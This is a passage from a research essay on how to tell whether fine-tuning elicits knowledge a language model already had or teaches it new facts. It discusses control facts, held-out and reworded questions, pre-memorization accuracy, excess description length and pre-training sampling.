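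The choice of names also affects the rest of the training run. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on invented facts with realistic names, it forgot more of its existing knowledge as the number of facts grew. With random codes as names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million facts. Controls with random codes would therefore have little effect on the known examples, but they involve less of the model's existing knowledge than real facts do. Controls with realistic names are probably a better match, but using many of them could slow or undo the learning that researchers want to measure.

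Researchers could avoid some of these problems by first making an invented person familiar to the model. They could train it on biographies that leave out the person's birthplace, then use the birthplace as a control. This resembles how Dang and colleagues created their known people, except that the model would not see the tested fact during this first stage. The extra training would change the model, however, and a few dozen biographies may not create the associations that a model has for a real person.

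Another option is to use real facts from after the model's pretraining data was collected, such as the record label of a musician's first album. The model may already know of the musician but can't have read the answer, though it might guess it from the musician's earlier work. Questions whose answers have changed, such as who is mayor of a town, would be poor controls because the model may have to unlearn the old answer.

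None of these controls matches an ordinary unknown fact in every respect, so a study would do better to use several kinds and calculate the likelihood ratio separately for each. If the model fits an example faster than nearly all the examples about invented people, recent facts and false answers, the case for prior knowledge is fairly strong. If the model is fast only compared with how it fits the false answers, the reason may be that it had no old answer to overwrite.

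## Tests that separate memorized answers from knowledge the model already had

Because control facts never match real ones exactly, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on when a model fits its training examples. They can test the model on questions it never trained on, reword the training questions, check whether it solves problems in its own way before it copies the training solutions, or measure how many bits of general information it took from the data. They can also look for the answers in the model before training begins.

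### Questions outside the training set

If a model trains on some facts and then gets other, unrelated facts right for the first time, those answers most likely come from pretraining, because they can't be inferred from the training set.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi ran this test with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of 39,354 terms for biological processes, molecular functions and parts of cells. Each term has its own code (mitochondrion is GO:0005739). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 terms and withheld another 400. Before training, the model gave the right code for 21 of the withheld terms. It began giving the right code for 22 of the other 379 (5.8%) at some point in 20 epochs of training, typically around epoch 3.

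The model had latent knowledge of about 40 of the 379 terms. The hazard ratio for latent knowledge was 13.67, compared with 2.72 for the medical terms that the model trained on directly. The 95% confidence interval for the latent knowledge ratio is wide, from 4.39 to 42.59, because the estimate depends on only 22 terms.

A newly correct answer on a withheld term is therefore much better evidence of prior knowledge than fast fitting is. The paper calls improvement on terms without latent knowledge negligible, but its text doesn't give a count. Even if only 15 of the 22 newly correct terms had latent knowledge, 38% of all terms with latent knowledge would have become correct, compared with 2% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of about 18. For the medical terms, the ratio for learning a term by epoch 3 was about 5.

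Failure on a withheld term is weak evidence that the model didn't already know it. Even if the model had latent knowledge of all 22 newly correct terms, it still never answered correctly for about 18 others whose right codes had appeared in its samples.

A newly correct answer also doesn't prove that the training content brought it out. The model got 43 Gene Ontology terms right before training, 22 in the training set and 21 outside it. It got 24 of these wrong at some epoch, and terms outside the training set were much more likely to be lost. Fine-tuning evidently can turn answers to withheld terms from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so an answer the model already ranked near the top may become correct just because the weights changed. Researchers could check for this by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on unrelated material and counting how many of the same terms became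 correct.

Gekhman and colleagues got their figure of at most 3.2% for Unknown test questions from a similar test of PaLM 2-S. Each cell below gives accuracy at early stopping, then after 50 epochs.

| Training set | MaybeKnown questions | WeaklyKnown questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 60.1%, 58.8% | 9.0%, 8.5% | 0.6%, 0.7% |
| MaybeKnown | 69.9%, 68.2% | 12.1%, 12.9% | 1.0%, 1.3% |
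| WeaklyKnown | 59.2%, 55.8% | 8.6%, 17.2% | 0.4%, 2.2% |
| Unknown | 52.9%, 36.6% | 6.5%, 12.2% | 0.6%, 3.2% |

The clearest sign of elicitation in the table is that accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions rose to 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown examples, almost 10 points higher than after training on HighlyKnown examples. Both training sets teach the same answer format, so the difference suggests that the model became better at using knowledge it held less firmly.

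The 3.2% is harder to interpret. It comes from the model that trained for 50 epochs on Unknown examples alone, whose accuracy on the full test set fell from 37.5% to 25.8% over the same period. Perhaps training on answers that the model had ranked low made it less likely to give the answer it had ranked first, and the answer it gave instead was occasionally right. The model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions also nearly doubled, which fits this explanation.

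Fitting known examples also helps on relations absent from the training set. On seven such relations, the regression coefficient for known examples was +3.2 points, less than half the 7.3 points for relations in the training set. The coefficient for unknown examples was −3.0 points.

None of these results show which *training* examples the model already knew, because a model can memorize its whole training set while also getting better at recalling other facts. Researchers could address this by splitting the training set in half, fine-tuning one copy of the model on each half, and testing each copy on the other half. This would test every fact on a model that hadn't trained on it, but would require a second fine-tuning run.

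### Rewording the training questions

A model that has stored an answer to one particular sentence may fail when the same question comes in different words. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tested this on five commercial models, using the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sell. Some of the facts came from news articles published in September 2024, after the models' training data ended. Others described 25 invented people with random names, such as Zihipel. They trained for up to 30 epochs, and another model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. These are the best scores at any epoch for the OpenAI models:

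| Model | News, original | News, reworded | People, original | People, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 66% | 99% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 91% | 19% |

Google's Gemini 1.5 models never answered more than 6% of the original questions correctly, so rewording could reveal nothing about them.

All the facts in the table were new to the models, so a wrong answer to a reworded question means that the model had tied the answer too closely to the original wording. GPT-4o mini answered 98% of the reworded news questions correctly even though it could not have known any of the news beforehand, so a right answer does not prove that the model already knew the fact.

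How informative the test is depends on the model. FineTuneBench doesn't include facts the models already knew, so this comparison assumes that any of them would answer 95% of reworded questions about such facts correctly. GPT-4o answered 19% of reworded questions about invented people correctly, so a right answer would be 5 times as likely if the model already knew the fact as if the fact was new, and a wrong answer would be 16 times as likely if the fact was new. GPT-4o mini answered 89% correctly, so those ratios would be only 1.07 and 2.2.

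The result also depends on when the model is tested. The OpenAI models had memorized the original questions after 10 to 20 epochs, but their scores on reworded ones were still rising at epoch 30. A model that fails a reworded question soon after fitting the original may need more training. The delay could be useful evidence, because a model that already knew a fact should be able to answer both versions at about the same time.

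When Wu and colleagues reworded the news questions, they also replaced the standing instructions and removed the "Question" and "Answer" labels, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. Testing known facts with the same changes would show how much.

Questions that require the model to use a fact are harder. After learning that Zihipel weighs 189 pounds, the model was tested on whether Zihipel weighs more than 150 pounds. Scores on such questions rose from 38% before training to 45% for GPT-4o mini and from 57% to 61% for GPT-4o, but fell from 63% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On questions that compared two people, only GPT-4o improved, from 34% to 39%. If the test had 150 questions, that gain is little more than the standard error of either score.

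The models could also be right for the wrong reason. One model learned that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024 was 103 degrees, and still answered 103 when the question gave the year as 2030. When Wu and colleagues gave the news questions future dates, the OpenAI models correctly declined to answer only 4% to 10% of the time. Because a model can repeat an answer even after a change to the question that should change the answer, a reworded question that keeps most of the original's names and numbers is a weak test.

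Models generalized less well from updated facts than from new ones, but the results varied by subject. After learning new names for programming functions, the models used the names correctly in 6% to 18% of coding tasks. After learning changes to medical guidelines, they correctly answered 30% to 54% of questions about imaginary patients. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may already contain several possible medical recommendations, so training only has to select one, whereas it has to teach an invented function name from scratch. If so, training on the medical updates partly elicited knowledge the model already had. But some of the patient questions have yes-or-no answers, which are easier to guess than a function name.

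### Accuracy before the model copies the solution

Math problems allow a different test, because a model can reach the right answer without copying the solution in its training data. In one problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. The training solution is 48 / 2 = 24 for May, then 48 + 24 = 72 altogether. A model that gives these steps in its own words has probably solved the problem, while one that reproduces the solution exactly may have only memorized it.

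Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, turned this idea into a measure. After each epoch, they sampled answers to every training problem and recorded the share with the right final answer. They also calculated the perplexity of the training solution, which falls towards 1 as the model becomes able to recite it. A problem counts as memorized once its perplexity is at or below a threshold $p$. (One sentence in the paper gives this inequality the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) For problem $i$ after epoch $m$, the *masked accuracy* is

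$$\text{Masked}_i(m) = \text{Acc}_i(m) \times \mathbb{1}[\text{Perplexity}_i(m) > p]$$

The last factor is 1 if the perplexity is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so accuracy after memorization doesn't count. *Pre-memorization accuracy* is the best masked accuracy so far, or the current accuracy if that is lower:

$$\text{PreMem}_i(m) = \min\left\{\max_{m' \leq m} \text{Masked}_i(m'),\ \text{Acc}_i(m)\right\}$$

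In this invented example, the threshold is 1.3 and the model ends with perfect accuracy on both problems:

| Epoch | Problem A, accuracy | Problem A, perplexity | Problem B, accuracy | Problem B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.9 | 0% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.5 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.2 | 100% | 1.1 |

Pre-memorization accuracy is 80% for problem A and 10% for problem B. The model could usually solve A before it could recite the solution, but it got B right only by copying the solution it had memorized.

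The measure, averaged over the training set, predicted accuracy on new problems very well. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K and on MATH, which is harder. They varied the number of epochs, the amount of data and the learning rate, which ranged from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$. The measure accounted for 94% of the variation in Llama's test accuracy on GSM8K and 95% on MATH. For Gemma, the figures were 97% and 88%. Ordinary training accuracy was a poor predictor, since several runs ended with nearly perfect scores on the training problems but very different ones on new problems.

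Part of this success comes from how the threshold was chosen. Kang and colleagues tried a range of values for each model and dataset and kept the one that best predicted test accuracy. The procedure therefore needs a test set, at least at first. But a threshold chosen on one to three runs also worked for other runs, and one chosen on half the test problems worked for the other half.

The measure also predicts how the model behaves on individual examples. After six epochs, Kang and colleagues started the model's solutions with "First" or "We know that", so that it could not simply recite them from the start. Accuracy on the training problems, which had been almost perfect, dropped sharply, and the drop was much larger for problems with low pre-memorization accuracy.

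High pre-memorization accuracy shows that the model could solve a problem without copying, but not whether it had that ability before fine-tuning or learned it from other training problems. Sampling answers before the first update would help to separate these cases. If the model already solved the problem in 75% of those samples, fine-tuning can't have added much. If it never solved the problem at first, it may have learned the method from other problems, or fine-tuning may have brought out an ability that didn't appear in the samples.

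### Counting the general information in bits

*Excess description length* measures how much of what a model takes from its training data helps with new examples. Donoway and colleagues start with the loss on each example just before the model trains on it. The sum of these losses is the *prequential code length*:

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$$

$\theta_{i-1}$ is the weights after training on the first $i-1$ examples, and $\ell$ is the loss on question $x_i$ with answer $y_i$. The sum is the number of bits needed to send all the answers to someone who has the questions and an identical copy of the model, if both copies train on each answer as it arrives.

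The excess description length (EDL) subtracts what $n$ new examples would cost under the final model $\theta^*$:

$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

$L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on held-out examples. The sum covers only the first epoch, but the final model may have trained for many more.

The table shows three invented cases with six training examples each. Every case starts with a loss of 4 bits, so the model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 16.

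| Loss in bits before training on | Dormant skill | New skill | Isolated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Example 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Example 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Example 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Example 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Example 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Sum | 7 | 18 | 24 |
| Final held-out loss | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Six new examples | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| EDL | 4 | 12 | 0 |

The dormant skill needs only 4 bits because the first example is almost enough to select it, while the new skill needs 12. For isolated facts the EDL is zero, and it stays at zero if the model later memorizes all six, as long as its held-out loss doesn't change. Subtracting the final loss on the training examples instead would give 24 bits, all from memorization.

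Pure memorization therefore adds nothing to the measure. Donoway and colleagues prove this for random answers that are unrelated across the training and test sets, assuming that the model's predictions for new examples stay close to uniform. In practice, a model that memorizes random answers often becomes too confident on new examples, which can make the EDL negative. If the held-out loss for isolated facts rose from 4 to 6 bits, the EDL would be $24 - 36 = -12$. Their proof that EDL is at least zero on average assumes that no training step is expected to make the model worse on new examples. They note that large learning rates and training well past the early-stopping point can break this condition.

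Their other toy models explain how elicitation and teaching might differ as the amount of data grows. If a task has 50 separate parts and each example shows one at random, a model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. Additional examples may become more useful as the model nears full coverage, so EDL per example can rise at first in teaching, whereas it should fall from the start in elicitation. If the held-out loss after each example equals the loss on the next one, EDL per example in the invented cases falls for the dormant skill, from 3 bits with one training example to 2 with two and 0.67 with six, and rises for the new skill, from 0 to 0.5 and then 2.

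Format learning can hide this pattern because it may make EDL per example fall before it rises, even when the skill is new. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself.

A less convincing argument uses a toy model to claim that a single yes-or-no answer can give a model much more than one bit of information about which rule governs a task. A surprising answer can do this. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", then a "yes" identifies the rule and provides 10 bits, but it happens only once in 1,024 times. On average, a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than one bit about the rule. Elicitation can still need few examples, because a pretrained model may be choosing among only a handful of likely rules.

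Donoway and colleagues preview a strong check of EDL. They first taught models multiplication in a different notation, to ensure the models had the skill, then trained them on the ordinary version. This reduced the information the models needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* similarly reports that a few bits from a single example are often enough for a model to reach much of its best performance on a skill it already has.

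*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* supports the same idea by limiting what training can change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap on some tasks. A hundred 16-bit numbers hold at most 1,600 bits, so most of the ability must already have been in the frozen weights.

EDL still has some of the problems of fitting speed. It adds up how far each loss is above the final held-out loss, so it grows when a model learns more slowly for any reason. Suppose a lower learning rate made the dormant skill take three times as many examples at each stage. With 18 examples, the losses would be 4 bits three times, 1 bit three times and 0.5 bits twelve times, a total of 21. Subtracting $18 \times 0.5 = 9$ leaves an EDL of 12 bits, the same as for the new skill. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the training method fixed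 when comparing models or tasks. Researchers would need to calibrate a cutoff between elicitation and teaching separately, for example on a skill they had deliberately taught some copies of the model beforehand.

A low EDL is also ambiguous without the held-out scores. It can mean that the model needed little information to improve a lot, that it could already do the task, or that it learned nothing general. EDL describes a whole training set, so it can't show which examples were known.

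### What the model can reach before training

In an argument without experiments, Li and Liu base their distinction between elicitation and creation on a quantity from physics called free energy:

$$F(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[E(x,y)] + \beta\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

The first term is the average energy of the trained model's answers, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the original model $p_0$. Minimizing the sum gives the reweighting formula that Li and Liu use to describe elicitation. For ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, the matching energy is

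$$E(x,y) = -\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the probability of an answer in the training data. If the data always give "Hubbard County" as the location of Benedict, the energy of that answer is about $-6.9\beta$ when the original model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and $-13.8\beta$ at one in a million. The energy is finite in both cases, so the formula alone doesn't separate old knowledge from new.

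A sudden improvement in the score doesn't separate memorized answers from knowledge the model already had either. Suppose a wrong answer starts at a probability of one half and the right one at one in a thousand, and training rewards the right answer more. At a reward advantage of $5\beta$, the right answer would be only 0.3 times as likely as the wrong one, but at $7\beta$ it would be 2.2 times as likely. The score could therefore jump even though the original model could already give the right answer.

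Li and Liu therefore look at how hard an answer is to find. If ordinary or repeated sampling can find it, making it more reliable is elicitation. They also describe two harder cases:

- The answer requires a chain of unlikely steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds half the time, only about one complete attempt in a million works. A search that checks each step and retries failures would need about 40 attempts at single steps.
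- The answer is out of reach without new information, tools or a different learning process.

The boundary between eliciting an ability and creating one is unclear when an answer requires a chain of unlikely steps. Li and Liu include search in the budget that defines what a model can reach, but they also count search during training as a way to extend that reach. The same search could therefore count either as part of the budget the model already had or as the method that created the ability.

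A test can also miss knowledge the model already had if it draws too few samples. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 1.7% chance of appearing in 170 samples, 9.5% in 1,000 and 95% in 30,000. Anyone who claims that training created an ability should therefore report how many samples they drew from the model before that training without finding it.

Reachability and EDL can lead to different conclusions about the same skill. A model might produce correct solutions once in a thousand attempts but still need many examples to produce them reliably. Li and Liu would call the result elicitation because the solutions were already reachable. Donoway and colleagues' measure, EDL, would be high because training had to supply a lot of information, so the result would look more like teaching.

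### When one exposure is enough to memorize an answer

If a model memorizes each answer after one exposure, fitting speed is not useful for telling which answers it already knew. The other tests differ in how well they work on such a model, and in whether they work on isolated facts such as the location of Benedict.

| Test | If one exposure is enough to memorize | On isolated facts |
|---|---|---|
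| Held-out questions | Still works | Can reveal facts the model already half knows |
| Reworded questions | Still works | Can reveal answers tied to one wording |
| Pre-memorization accuracy | Requires a check before the first exposure | Does not work on short answers |
| Excess description length | Still works if no fact appears twice | Near zero if the facts are new |
| Sampling before training | Still works | Works up to the number of samples |

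If the model had memorized every solution by the end of the first epoch, its pre-memorization accuracy would be zero on every problem, even those it could solve. Researchers could avoid this by sampling the model's answer to each problem just before first training on it. EDL already uses this order. A short answer such as "Hubbard County", though, contains no separate reasoning to compare, so any correct answer is identical to the training solution.

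Repeated facts complicate EDL. If the first epoch contains five paraphrases of each fact, as in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's training set, a model that memorizes quickly will have a low loss on the last four. This would push EDL below zero if the held-out set contains entirely different facts. If it contains further paraphrases of the same facts, memorized facts would count as general information. The choice of held-out set depends on whether researchers want to measure learning about the trained facts or about the subject as a whole.

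EDL and pre-memorization accuracy also work only on tasks whose examples share structure. If one in 10,000 test questions is about Benedict, and learning where Benedict is saves the model 10 bits on each of those questions, the average held-out loss falls by only 0.001 bits.

Researchers still have two good ways to test a single isolated fact. They can sample the model's answer many times before training, or fine-tune a copy of the model on other facts in the same format and check whether it then gives the answer. The second method would miss many known facts, as it did for terms in the Gene Ontology, but it could find some that limited sampling had missed.
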